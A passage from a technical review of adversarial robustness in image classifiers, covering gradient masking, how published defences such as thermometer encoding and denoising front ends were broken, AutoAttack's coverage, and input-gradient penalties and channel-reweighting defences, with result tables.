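The FGSM-trained network passes most of the checks. PGD is a stronger attack on it than FGSM or SPSA, and reduces its accuracy to zero when the budget is unlimited. The only sign of hidden gradients is an adversarial accuracy higher than its clean accuracy. Adversarial Interpolation fails the unlimited-budget check, but Feature Scatter passes it. The sign of hidden gradients in Feature Scatter is that its accuracy falls by only 6 percentage points when the budget doubles, compared with 28 for the best published network.

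The network with gradient clipping shows none of the signs that Athalye and colleagues listed. Gomes classed it as masked because of an additional sign, a large gap between its accuracy under FGSM and under the strongest attack. A large gap shows that FGSM is a poor test of a network's robustness, but such a gap can occur without any defence. An undefended ResNet-18 in the same experiment fell from 43.0% accuracy under FGSM to zero under AutoAttack.

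Gomes also wanted to measure the degree of masking without building a new attack for every defence. One proposed measure is the average l2 norm of the input gradient. Gomes expected masked networks to have larger gradients, because the loss of an FGSM-trained network has a sharp peak close to the image. But saturated networks have gradients of exactly zero, so a very small norm can also be a sign of masking. A second measure is the cosine similarity between the gradient at the image and the direction that leads to the highest loss within the budget, estimated with PGD. It is close to 1 when the gradient points in nearly that direction. A defence that stops PGD from finding this direction will distort the measure.

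Gomes concluded that some of the proposed measures track the extent of masking. They take less computation than a strong attack and are useful for comparing versions of a defence during development, but a better attack could still find adversarial examples against a defence that scores well.

### Nine defences from 2018

Athalye and colleagues tested the checklist and their attacks on nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference. They chose defences that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients. The attacks broke six of these completely and one partially, using the budgets in the original papers. The table gives accuracy in per cent for some of these defences.

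| Defence | Claimed | After attack | How the attack obtained a useful gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50 | 0 | Replaced the jumps in the encoding with ramps on the backward pass |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80 | 30 | The same |
| Input transformations, such as JPEG compression | Over 60 | 0 | Skipped the transformation on the backward pass and averaged over random choices |
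| Random resizing and padding | 32.8 | 0 | Averaged over random choices |
| PixelDefend, which cleans images with a generative model | 46 | 9 | Used an approximation of the cleaning step on the backward pass |

Xie and colleagues, who proposed random resizing and padding, considered an attack that covers many random choices but dismissed it as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues made it practical with expectation over transformation (EOT), the same averaging over random draws that they used on SAP.

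The partial success was against Defense-GAN, which replaces each MNIST image with the closest one that a generative model can produce. The attack worked 45% of the time. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generative model's own images, which a perfect version of the defence would leave unchanged. The real version only approximates the closest image, and its errors interfered with the attack.

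The two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients were both forms of adversarial training. PGD training kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031. Cascade adversarial training had a reported accuracy of only 16% at half that budget, and the attack reduced it to 15%.

### Thirteen defences that had tried adaptive attacks

By 2020, nearly every new defence paper included an attack designed to break its own defence, compared with about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen defences from leading conferences and substantially weakened all of them with existing techniques, so the number of attacks in a paper had been a poor measure of their quality.

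Sometimes the original attack stopped too early. One defence, which trained a group of networks to disagree about the wrong classes, had a reported accuracy of 48.4% at a budget of 0.01. Tripling the attack's step size lowered accuracy to 26%. With 50 steps it fell to 20%, with 250 steps to 10%, and with three attempts per image to 7%. A different type of attack, which starts from a heavily altered image and moves back towards the original, lowered accuracy to 5%, and to 0% after several attempts. The original evaluation used three attacks with ten steps each, but all three were closely related to PGD and shared its problems.

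In another case, the attack optimised the wrong loss. A defence called Max-Mahalanobis training assigns each class a target vector and predicts the class whose target is closest to the network's output. When the negative distances were used as logits, one was near 0 and the others were near −200, so the softmax saturated much as it does after defensive distillation. Dividing the logits by a constant lowered accuracy under attack only from 24% to 18%. Tramèr and colleagues then dropped the softmax and minimised the distance to each wrong target in turn, which reduced accuracy to less than 0.5%.

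An attack can also fail despite having good gradients if increasing its loss doesn't necessarily change the prediction. One defence trained a separate detector for each class and predicted the class whose detector gave the highest score. The original attack tried to raise the highest score among the detectors for the wrong classes. It could do this by raising every detector's score equally, including the correct one's, which left the prediction unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues instead raised one wrong class's score relative to all the others. Accuracy fell from 55% to 37%, with 5% of clean images rejected as suspicious. The search for masked gradients would not have found this mistake, because the original attack was successfully maximising its loss.

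A simpler bug affected the evaluation of a defence that detects adversarial examples. At one budget, PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with the cross-entropy loss and more than 32% of the time with a margin loss. These success rates usually differ by a few percentage points. The PGD code left out the sign operation, so the size of each step depended on the size of the gradient, and cross-entropy gradients are tiny when a network is confident.

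Both surveys also found combinations that were weaker than adversarial training alone. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training kept 30% accuracy, while adversarial training without it kept about 50%. ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs them, kept 32% with adversarial training, compared with over 40% for adversarial training alone. As with k-WTA, the attack used during training was probably too weak.

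### What AutoAttack covers

A fixed set of attacks at least prevents designers from choosing weak settings. AutoAttack, introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, has four parts:

- APGD with the cross-entropy loss, run once.
- APGD with a targeted difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, also aimed at nine classes.
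- Square Attack, with 5,000 queries per image.

AutoAttack counts an image as correctly classified only if all four of its attacks fail on it. This matters when the attacks succeed on different images. If one attack fools images 1 to 40 out of 100 and another fools images 31 to 70, each leaves 60% accuracy but together they leave 30%.

The DLR loss is particularly relevant to damping. Mahmood and colleagues used a two-class version of it on ballots. The original, untargeted form is:

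DLR = −(z_y − maxᵢ≠y zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

where z_y is the logit of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. Suppose the logits are 5, 3 and 1, and the first class is correct. The loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying all the logits by 100 gives −(500 − 300)/(500 − 100), which is again −0.5. Dividing them all by 100 changes nothing either.

Rescaling the logits therefore changes neither the DLR loss nor its gradient with respect to the image. This gives an attack a usable gradient despite uniform damping of the logits or the saturated softmax that makes cross-entropy gradients vanish after defensive distillation. The DLR loss can't restore a gradient that has vanished inside the network, for example in saturated sigmoid units, or one that a rounding step has removed.

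AutoAttack includes Square Attack partly to cover such cases, but it still missed some. It was run on four of the defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke, and only partially succeeded on two. Tramèr and colleagues argue that no automatic tool can be comprehensive because, for any fixed attack, someone could build a defence that stops it without being robust. The automated search that outperformed AutoAttack on a k-WTA network partly addresses this problem by assembling a new attack for each defence, but it uses a fixed collection of parts, so the argument applies to it too.

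### A front end that resists standard attacks

A network made only of ordinary differentiable layers can still lack usable gradients. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa, 2024) describes an example, built by placing a small denoising network in front of an already trained classifier. The denoiser consists of standard convolutional layers with a skip connection, a shortcut that carries the image around the layers. Designers normally add skip connections to help gradients flow.

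They froze the classifier and trained only the front end on adversarial examples, for at most one pass through the data and with a learning rate of about one millionth. The front end therefore stayed close to the identity function and barely changed each image. The same procedure worked every time, on three data sets and several types of classifier.

The table gives accuracy in per cent on 500 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. An ensemble is three networks, and the system picks one at random for each query. The AutoAttack column covers APGD and FAB for single networks, and Square Attack and APGD with averaged gradients for the ensemble. The last column is for PGD with the front end left out of the gradient calculation.

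| Network | No attack | PGD | AutoAttack | Square Attack alone | Front end bypassed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 91 | 0 | – | 1 | – |
| ResNet-18 with front end | 91 | 88 | 75 | 1 | 0 |
| Ensemble of ResNet-18s | 92 | 2 | – | 76 | – |
| Ensemble with front ends | 91 | 89 | 70 | 74 | 3 |

Adding the front end raised accuracy from 0% to 88% under PGD with 50 steps and five restarts. Boytsov and colleagues then bypassed the front end by using the classifier's gradient as if it weren't there. They still added each perturbation to the original image and tested it on the whole network. Accuracy fell back to 0%, so the classifier's own gradient was enough to fool it as easily as before.

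For the single network, the usual signs would have revealed the problem. Square Attack reduced accuracy to 1%, and an attack that estimated gradients from small differences in the loss reduced it to 5%. On ordinary adversarially trained networks, estimated gradients made a weaker attack than exact ones, as expected. One ResNet-18 kept 53% accuracy under the estimated-gradient attack and 42% under standard PGD. The accuracy of adversarially trained networks with front ends also never reached zero, even when the perturbation budget allowed any image.

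Random selection made the black-box sign much harder to see. Square Attack keeps a change if it raises the loss, but when each query goes to a different network, switching networks also changes the loss. The ensemble without front ends shows this effect, since it kept 76% under Square Attack but only 2% under PGD. AutoAttack was largely ineffective when the front ends blocked its gradient attacks and random selection blocked its query-based attack.

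The gap grew further when the researchers used classifiers with some prior adversarial training, at a budget of 2/255. An ensemble of these with front ends kept 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, but examples built on the classifiers without their front ends reduced it to 18.2%. The best CIFAR-10 result that the paper cites from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks defences by accuracy under AutoAttack, was 71.1%, from a network trained with extra data.

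RobustBench does not accept randomised defences, so this ensemble could not have topped the leaderboard. But anyone can download AutoAttack and run it on a randomised defence. The software detects the randomness and prints an easily missed warning that recommends a version for randomised defences. That version contains only gradient attacks, which the front end blocks.

AutoAttack's large failure required masked gradients as well as randomness. Boytsov and colleagues also built ensembles from three different architectures with ordinary adversarial training and no front ends. With training at 8/255, the individual networks averaged 52% accuracy under PGD and the ensemble reached 64%, which suggests that randomness was protecting it. AutoAttack, which averages gradients over several draws, reduced the ensemble's accuracy to 47%.

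Boytsov and colleagues checked for numerical errors but did not establish why so little training masks the gradient so strongly. A designer could therefore produce a similar network by accident, without rounding, saturation or any other component that would raise suspicion.

### Testing a damping defence

These experiments suggest a sequence of steps for checking whether damping has made a classifier harder to fool.

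1. Fix the defence, the norm and the budget before designing the attack. Any later change to the defence calls for a new attack.
2. Inspect the logits and input gradients on clean images. Count the entries that are exactly zero, and look for gaps between logits that are large enough to make the softmax round to 0 or 1.
3. Run PGD with a loss based on the logits, aimed at each wrong class in turn. Vary the step size, add restarts, and keep adding steps until accuracy stops falling. If the defence is random, average the gradient over many draws at every step. Fixing the draw can also help with diagnosis, as it did for "Ensemble Everything Everywhere".
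4. Switch the damping off while the attack computes gradients. Restore the pruned units, lower the gain of saturated ones, or leave out the added layer, but always test the altered image on the complete defended classifier. Run the attack with the damping left on as well, since the substitute gradient is sometimes worse than the real one.
5. Build adversarial examples on the original, undamped classifier and transfer them. Then run Square Attack and an attack that estimates slopes over a distance comparable to the budget.
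6. Plot accuracy against the budget, from zero up to a budget that allows any image. Investigate a curve that flattens out, rises, or ends above zero.
7. For each image, keep the most damaging result from all the attacks. Compare the total with the same classifier without damping, under equally strong attacks. If the defence includes adversarial training, compare it with adversarial training alone.

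## Penalising the input gradient during training

Saturation, pruning and k-WTA all change how a network's layers behave. A gradient penalty leaves the layers alone and changes the loss that training minimises, by adding a term that grows with the input gradient:

ℓ(x) + λ‖∇ₓℓ(x)‖²,

where ℓ(x) is the loss on image x and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The finished network has no rounding step, random choice or added layer to obstruct an attack. But its slope could still be small at the training images and steep close by, so it needs the same tests as any other damping defence.

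### From double backpropagation to a defence

Drucker and LeCun introduced this penalty in the early 1990s to help networks generalise to new data. They called the method double backpropagation because it uses two backward passes. The first computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the inputs. The second differentiates the size of that gradient with respect to the weights, so training can adjust them to make the gradient smaller.

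Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) tested the penalty as a defence in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks by Regularizing their Input Gradients*. The original paper on defensive distillation had mentioned the idea, but as far as they knew nobody had analysed it. They trained a small convolutional network on three image datasets of digits and letters, using the squared l2 norm of the cross-entropy gradient as the penalty. For comparison, they trained the same network normally, with distillation, and with adversarial training on FGSM examples at ε = 0.3. They then generated FGSM examples from each network and tested them on all the others.

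The penalised networks held up well against examples built on other networks. Adversarial training sometimes did slightly better up to ε = 0.3, and the penalty generally did better beyond that. However, examples built on a penalised network seemed to fool it, and they fooled the other networks equally well. The usual sign of gradient masking is that transferred attacks work better than direct ones, but here the direct attack worked better.

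The good results against transferred examples are weak evidence of robustness. Ross and Doshi-Velez chose λ to maximise accuracy on transferred FGSM examples, the kind of attack the penalty then did best against, and one-step transferred attacks are weak. Their attacks with no limit on the perturbation are more informative, and on MNIST these often turned a 0 or a 1 into something that looked like the target digit. This should happen if a network isn't masking its gradients, whereas Nayebi and Ganguli's attacks on saturated networks could not turn some 3s into 7s.

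### The first-order link with adversarial training

Adversarial training tries to minimise the largest loss within the budget. For a small perturbation δ, the loss is approximately linear:

ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + ∇ℓ(x)·δ.

The last term has the same form as the change in a linear classifier's score. Under an l-infinity budget, the attacker maximises it by moving every pixel by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign, which gives

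max ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁.

Under an l2 budget, the l2 norm of the gradient replaces the l1 norm. In general, the penalty uses the dual norm of the gradient, which is the largest value that ∇ℓ(x)·δ can take when δ has size 1. For small budgets, adding ε times this norm to the loss therefore approximates adversarial training without searching for a perturbation.

The squared penalty corresponds to a slightly different attacker. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (Finlay and Oberman, 2021) replaces the fixed budget with a deduction from the attacker's gain that grows with the square of the perturbation's size. If the gradient has dual norm g, the attacker chooses the perturbation size r to maximise gr − r²/(2c). The best size is r = cg, so this attacker makes larger changes to images with steeper gradients. The resulting maximum is cg²/2, which is a squared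 gradient penalty.

Both derivations ignore curvature, which is how fast the slope changes as the image changes. Suppose the margin at distance t from an image, along some direction, is

m(t) = 0.2 − 500t².

The gradient is zero at t = 0, so a gradient penalty has nothing to reduce, and the linear approximation predicts that no perturbation will change the prediction. But the margin reaches zero at t = 0.02, well within a budget of 8/255 (about 0.031). A margin of 0.2 − 5t has a slope of −5 at the image but doesn't reach zero until t = 0.04, so the image with the larger gradient is twice as far from an error.

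Finlay and Oberman include this effect in a bound for each image. Let ω(ε) be the largest error that the linear approximation can make, at any image, for a perturbation of size ε or less. No such perturbation can change a correct prediction if

margin > ε × (dual norm of the margin's gradient) + ω(ε).

For a smooth function whose second derivative never exceeds C in size, ω(ε) is at most Cε²/2. In the example, C is 1,000, so at ε = 0.02 the curvature term is 0.2 and uses up the whole margin.

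### Measuring the slope over a short distance

Double backpropagation is expensive on large networks, so Finlay and Oberman estimated the gradient's size from two values of the loss. They computed the gradient's direction d, moved the image a distance h in that direction, and penalised

((ℓ(x + hd) − ℓ(x))/h)².

They treated d as fixed when updating the weights, so they didn't need second derivatives. They then attacked 1,000 images with PGD, the Carlini–Wagner attack, a gradient-free attack that moves along the decision boundary, and LogBarrier, which does not rely only on the local gradient. For each image, they kept the result of the best attack. The table shows their CIFAR-10 error rates converted to accuracy in per cent, under l-infinity budgets.

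| Training | No attack | 2/255 | 8/255 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6 | 29.2 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Adversarial, ε = 2/255 | 93.8 | 83.2 | 46.1 | 10.8 |
| Adversarial, ε = 8/255 | 83.7 | 77.1 | 54.0 | 12.1 |
| Exact gradient penalty | 87.4 | 66.1 | 19.6 | 9.9 |
| Penalty over a distance, h = 0.1 | 91.0 | 81.5 | 41.3 | 5.2 |

Finlay and Oberman describe adversarial training as about 5 percentage points more robust than their best networks. That understates the gap at 8/255, where the better adversarially trained network leads by nearly 13 points but is much less accurate on clean images.

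The approximate penalty beat the exact one on every measure in the table. Finlay and Oberman explain that the difference between the two losses also depends on the curvature between x and x + hd, so minimising it lowers ω as well as the slope. Accuracy at 8/255 depended strongly on the distance h, and was 30.1% with h = 0.01, 41.3% with h = 0.1, and 16.1% with h = 1.

The version for l-infinity attacks moves every pixel by the same amount in the direction of the gradient's sign. This makes x + hd a small FGSM example, so the network processes perturbed images during training. The method is therefore partway between a pure gradient penalty and adversarial training.

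The exact penalty may have another weakness, because a network can shrink its cross-entropy gradient by becoming more confident, as distilled networks do, without making the margin less sensitive. One of Finlay and Oberman's results fits that pattern. The exact l2 penalty reduced the average gradient of the margin only from 3.05 to 2.75, while the approximate version reduced it to 0.35. But penalised networks don't always become that confident. Ross and Doshi-Velez's still gave the other classes small but non-zero probabilities, which vanished in the distilled networks.

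On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Finlay and Oberman trained a penalised network in 34 hours on four consumer graphics cards, compared with 20 hours for an ordinary one. They counted a prediction as correct if the right class was among the five highest scores. The penalty lowered accuracy on clean images from 93.1% to 89.7% and raised accuracy at a budget of 2/255 from 9.8% to 47.2%. At 8/255, the penalised network's accuracy was only 4.1%. They had no adversarially trained ImageNet network for comparison because training one would have taken too long.

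They concluded that the penalty does not mask gradients, and the attacks support this better than the per-image bounds do. PGD found the closest adversarial example on most images, although another attack did better on a significant share. The bounds need a value for ω, which Finlay and Oberman could only estimate by sampling, with the same statistical method as CLEVER. For the best penalised network, the estimated bound implied at least 44.7% accuracy at 8/255, but the attacks reduced accuracy to 41.3%. A valid bound can't be wrong in that direction, so these are estimates and not certificates. (A bound based on a single slope limit for the whole input space was valid in principle but useless under l-infinity attacks, because it guaranteed 0% accuracy at every budget.)

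### Penalising changes in individual neurons

In *Adversarial Robustness via Stochastic Regularization of Neural Activation Sensitivity* (2020), Fidel, Bitton and colleagues added two penalties to the loss of an already trained network and continued training it. The first acts on the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every class score with respect to every pixel, and is meant to push the decision boundary away from the images. The second is meant to make adversarial examples harder to find. It randomly perturbs each image five times, at a fixed l2 distance, and penalises the resulting changes in the output of every neuron.

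The Jacobian penalty is closer to what a defence needs. When it acts on the logits, the network can't reduce it just by becoming more confident, because saturating the softmax doesn't shrink the logits' gradients. The network could still reduce the penalty by shrinking all its logits together, but the cross-entropy loss counteracts that.

The neuron penalty is more doubtful. Fidel and colleagues expect it to bring the loss gradient close to zero around the training data and so make gradient-based attacks ineffective, which is close to a description of gradient masking. Random perturbations are also a poor substitute for an attack, as they were in the noise training that accompanied the bounded ReLU.

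Another problem with the formula is that it divides each neuron's change by the neuron's average activation, then multiplies by that same average. The two cancel, leaving only the raw size of the changes, which uniform damping would also reduce.

Fidel and colleagues report that the combination withstands gradient-based, adaptive and boundary attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, all under l2 budgets. Boundary attacks are the most relevant because they don't use the gradient of the loss, but the Jacobian penalty alone could account for the resistance to them.

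### Nearly matching adversarial training on ImageNet

Until 2024, gradient penalties had not competed with adversarial training on large data sets. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, came close using only unperturbed images. They started from a pretrained Swin Transformer, an image classifier that processes a picture in patches, and trained it for 100 epochs (passes through the training data) with the loss

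0.8 ℓ(x) + 1.2 ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁, with ε = 4/255.

With both weights set to 1, this would be the first-order estimate of the worst-case loss. The published formula also divides ε by 0.225 to account for pixel scaling. The comparison network was trained adversarially from the same starting point, with three PGD steps per image. The table gives percentage accuracy, with AutoAttack at three l-infinity budgets.

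| Training | No attack | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8 | 72.0 | 66.2 | 51.6 |
| Adversarial, ε = 4/255 | 77.2 | 72.5 | 67.4 | 56.1 |

Training with the penalty reached 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training at a perturbation size of 4/255. An ordinary training step takes two passes through the network, one forward and one backward. The penalty takes five, while three-step adversarial training takes eight. In practice, training on a batch of images with the penalty took 63% as long as with adversarial training.

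Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues ran several checks for gradient masking. PGD with 100 steps left 54% accuracy, while examples transferred from the adversarially trained network left 63.6%, so the direct attack was stronger. Doubling the number of steps in AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks lowered accuracy by only 0.02 percentage points, and adding more attacks lowered it by 0.08. Accuracy also fell smoothly towards zero as the perturbation budget grew. One would expect these results from a network with usable gradients. However, the researchers evaluated their own defence, and a new attack by someone else would be a stronger test.

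They also tried training on FGSM examples, which relies on the same linear approximation. That network eventually collapsed, while the penalised network did not. At one point the FGSM-trained network had 52% accuracy under FGSM but only 9.8% under PGD with 100 steps. A likely reason is that FGSM training measures the loss only at the full distance ε, so the loss can rise and fall again in between, as Gomes observed. The penalty acts on the slope at the image, which makes a sharp peak next to the image harder to form.

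The penalty also reduced curvature, although its formula has no curvature term. The researchers measured curvature as the largest second derivative of the loss in any direction. On average, this was about a million in the ordinary network, 0.79 in the network trained with the penalty, and 0.75 in the adversarially trained network. The average gradients of the two robust networks were also almost equal at clean images.

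As the researchers moved images further along the direction of an attack, the gradient and the loss rose faster in the penalised network than in the adversarially trained one. The curvature term predicts this faster rise, which probably explains much of the remaining gap at 4/255. In support of this explanation, one extra epoch of training on PGD examples with the penalty took the adversarially trained network from 56.1% to 56.5%, a small improvement on a network that was already robust.

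On CIFAR-10, at a budget of 8/255, the penalised network kept 39.6% accuracy under AutoAttack and the adversarially trained network kept 42.1%. The adversarially trained network was a weak baseline, since the PGD-trained network that Athalye and colleagues tested in 2018 kept 47% at about the same budget. The result therefore shows that the two methods were close under one training recipe, but not that the penalty competes with the best adversarial training.

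### Why smooth activations matter

Earlier work had mostly applied gradient penalties to networks with ReLU units. To find out whether this mattered, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues took a pretrained ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and replaced its ReLUs with GeLU or SiLU units. These have a similar shape to ReLU but bend gradually instead of having a corner at zero. After briefly retraining each version, they trained it for 50 epochs with either the gradient penalty or adversarial training. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

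| Training | Activation | No attack | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | ReLU | 16.9 | 6.8 |
| Gradient penalty | GeLU | 60.3 | 30.0 |
| Gradient penalty | SiLU | 61.8 | 30.6 |
| Adversarial | ReLU | 59.5 | 31.6 |
| Adversarial | GeLU | 59.3 | 32.6 |
| Adversarial | SiLU | 60.6 | 33.4 |

Switching from ReLU to GeLU raised robust accuracy by 23 percentage points with the penalty but only 1 point with adversarial training.

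A single ReLU unit with output 10 · max(0, x + b) shows why. At the input x = 0, its slope is 10 if b is 0.01 and zero if b is −0.01. Lowering b slightly would therefore remove the slope, but the derivative of the slope with respect to b is zero in both cases, because the slope changes only where x + b = 0. Gradient descent on the penalty therefore doesn't move b. It can only shrink the weights, which the network also needs to tell the classes apart. With GeLU, the slope changes gradually with b, so its derivative can guide gradient descent in adjusting b.

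Corners also make a low slope at the image a less reliable guide to the slope nearby. With b at −0.01, the slope is zero at x = 0 but jumps to 10 as soon as x exceeds 0.01. A smooth unit can also become steep, but its slope changes gradually.

The table fits the first explanation better. The penalised ReLU network lost most of its accuracy on clean images, so training had failed. If the only problem had been steep slopes just beyond the training images, the network should still have classified clean images well. The corners may also help to explain Finlay and Oberman's results, since they used ReLU networks and a corner between two points can affect the difference between the losses at those points.

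The gradient's size changes drastically early in training, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that accuracy could crash even on smooth networks if the learning rate was too high or the optimiser didn't adapt its step sizes. ReLU failed with the training recipe they used, but a different recipe might work at the same penalty strength.

### Concentrating gradients on image edges

The input gradient looked like a faint outline of the picture in the robust networks and like noise in the ordinary one. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured this by correlating the gradient's size at each pixel with the strength of the edges there. The correlation was about +0.57 for both robust networks and −0.44 for the ordinary one.

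To test whether this pattern could itself produce robustness, they trained a network without a penalty on the gradient's length. For each image they picked a class at random, favouring those to which the network gave a high probability, and computed the gradient of that class's logit. They rewarded a high cosine similarity between this gradient and a map of the image's edges. Like the penalties that Bender and colleagues used to spread sensitivity across pixels, this reward depends only on the gradient's direction, so uniform damping can't increase it.

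The resulting network had 76.8% accuracy on clean images and 35.0% under AutoAttack at 4/255. The second figure is about 60% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training, although the network had never trained on adversarial examples. The researchers took this as significant evidence that gradients resembling the image directly cause robustness.

Another of their experiments counts against that explanation. They tried aligning the size of the gradient with the edges, ignoring its sign. Training concentrated the gradient on the edges, but its sign flipped rapidly from pixel to pixel and the network was still not robust.

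The successful version may work because it aligns the gradients of several likely classes with the same map. The distance to a decision boundary depends on the difference between two classes' gradients, as in the DeepFool formula. If the gradients point the same way and have similar lengths, a perturbation changes both logits by similar amounts, so the margin barely changes. Measuring the gradient of the margin during training would test this explanation.

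### The cost in accuracy

A network whose output changes less with its input is also less able to separate similar images from different classes. The penalised Swin Transformer was 6.4 percentage points less accurate on clean images than the one trained ordinarily, a slightly smaller loss than with adversarial training. Raising the penalty weight from 1.2 to 1.4 increased robust accuracy from 51.6% to 52.5% but lowered clean accuracy by another 1.5 points.

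Finlay and Oberman found a steeper trade-off on CIFAR-10. Making their l2 penalty ten times stronger raised the average distance to the nearest adversarial example from 0.63 to 0.81, but lowered clean accuracy from 92.0% to 79.7%. The trade-off depends on the method, though. When they switched from the exact l1 penalty to the approximate one, clean and robust accuracy both improved.

Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, looks for the trade-off in the classifier's last layer. Wang compares an ordinary last layer, which scores each class by multiplying the network's features z by that class's weight vector, with one that predicts the class whose centre is closest to z in l2 distance. Sensitivity is defined as the change in a class's score divided by the score. Wang shows that the ordinary layer is almost always more sensitive in high dimensions, because z is nearly perpendicular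 to most of the weight vectors, so their scores are close to zero and a small change is relatively large. On this account, high sensitivity helps the ordinary layer distinguish similar classes but also exposes it to attack.

The definition divides by the wrong quantity, because what matters is the change relative to the margin. Adding 100 to every score would make this sensitivity tiny without altering a single prediction. The two kinds of layer are also more alike than the comparison suggests. The squared distance to a class centre w is

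‖z − w‖² = ‖z‖² + ‖w‖² − 2z·w,

and ‖z‖² is the same for every class. Choosing the nearest centre is therefore equivalent to choosing the largest value of z·w − ‖w‖²/2, which is an ordinary last layer with a particular constant for each class. For the same features and vectors, the decision boundary is identical. Any real gain in robustness has to come from the features or centres that the network learns.

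Wang's experiments with the simple distance layer had mixed results. The layer improved one adversarially trained CIFAR-100 network by 4.6% under a single gradient-based attack. On an ImageNet network, it lowered clean accuracy from 78.5% to 76.5% and robust accuracy from 58.3% to 55.1%, so lower sensitivity in this sense did not make that network more robust.

A more elaborate version combines fixed class centres with others computed from the ordinary layer's predictions on each batch of images. On four adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, it raised robust accuracy by 1.6 to 5.6 percentage points and lowered clean accuracy by 1.1 to 2.5. The robust figures are uncertain, so this may not be the expected trade-off. The new layer makes a hard choice between classes, which obscures its gradient, so Wang attacked it with examples built on two substitute networks, then with Square Attack.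 One substitute was the original classifier, so the same examples attacked the original using its exact gradients and the modified version using only approximate ones. That difference could account for gains of a few points.

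## Reweighting channels by their relevance to the prediction

A gradient penalty reduces the network's overall sensitivity to its input, regardless of which channels an attack works through. Other researchers have tried to identify the channels that adversarial examples disturb and scale them down. They add a small module that computes a multiplier for each channel, separately for every image. They nearly always combine this module with adversarial training, so the results should be compared with those of adversarial training alone.

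### Which channels adversarial examples activate

Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Channel-wise Activation Suppressing*, reported that adversarial examples activate a network's channels more strongly and more evenly than ordinary images do. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *CIFS*, looked at which channels these were. They used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, whose last convolutional block produces 512 channels. The network averages each channel over the image and feeds the averages a₁, …, a₅₁₂ into a linear layer, so the logit of class c is, apart from a constant,

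z_c = Σ w_ci aᵢ.

They called a channel positively relevant to a class if its weight for that class is positive, and negatively relevant otherwise. Then they sorted the channels by weight and compared the average activations for ordinary test images with those for PGD-20 examples.

In a network with ordinary training, images of a class mostly activated the channels that were positively relevant to that class, while adversarial versions of those images tended to activate the negatively relevant ones. Adversarial training made the two patterns much more similar, but about 150 of the negatively relevant channels were still far more active on adversarial images.

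Yan and colleagues also found that, under PGD-20, the adversarially trained network kept 69.0% accuracy on cars but only 16.7% on cats. The most active channels for cars were usually those with the largest weights, while those for cats ranked roughly 26th to 125th by weight. Yan and colleagues hypothesised that a network would be more robust if negatively relevant channels were suppressed and the activation of the others matched their relevance.

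Yan's doctoral thesis, *Towards Adversarial Robustness of Deep Vision Algorithms* (2022), states the premise as a causal claim that adversarial images mislead a classifier by over-activating the negatively relevant channels and under-activating the positively relevant ones. The measurements support this claim less than they appear to, because the last layer is linear. Suppose the gap between the logits for "cat" and "dog" is 2a₁ − a₂, and a picture of a cat gives a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 0.5. The gap is 1.5. To make "dog" win, an attacker has to lower a₁, raise a₂ or do both. Any successful attack must do something similar, whatever made the network vulnerable.

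The definition of relevance also uses only the weights for one class, while the prediction depends on differences between classes. A channel with a weight of −1 for "cat" and −2 for every other class counts as negatively relevant to "cat", but activating it raises the "cat" score relative to the others.

Two later defences cast doubt on the idea that a robust network has to respond to clean and adversarial images in the same way. *Element-wise scaling*, described below, made the activations of clean and adversarial images differ more than adversarial training alone did. *Improving Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks Using Element-Wise Activation Scaling* (2022) suggests this could be a new direction for defences. Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, likewise present a clearer separation between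 the two kinds of image as a strength of their module. They measured the overall size of the activations, not which channels were active, so their result doesn't directly contradict the earlier one. But if designers can treat both similar and different activations as signs of robustness, activation patterns can't show whether a defence works.

### Multipliers that depend on a first guess

A channel that counts against "cat" may count in favour of "dog", so a module can't tell which channels to suppress without first guessing the class. The method that Bai and colleagues proposed, channel-wise activation suppressing (CAS), makes this guess with a small auxiliary classifier inside the network:

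1. Average each channel over the image.
2. Use an auxiliary linear classifier to score every class from these averages.
3. Take the auxiliary classifier's weights for one class. During training this is the correct class, and at test time it is the class with the highest auxiliary score.
4. Multiply each channel by its weight for that class, and pass the result to the next layer.

The training loss includes the auxiliary classifier's own errors, so the auxiliary classifier and the rest of the network learn together.

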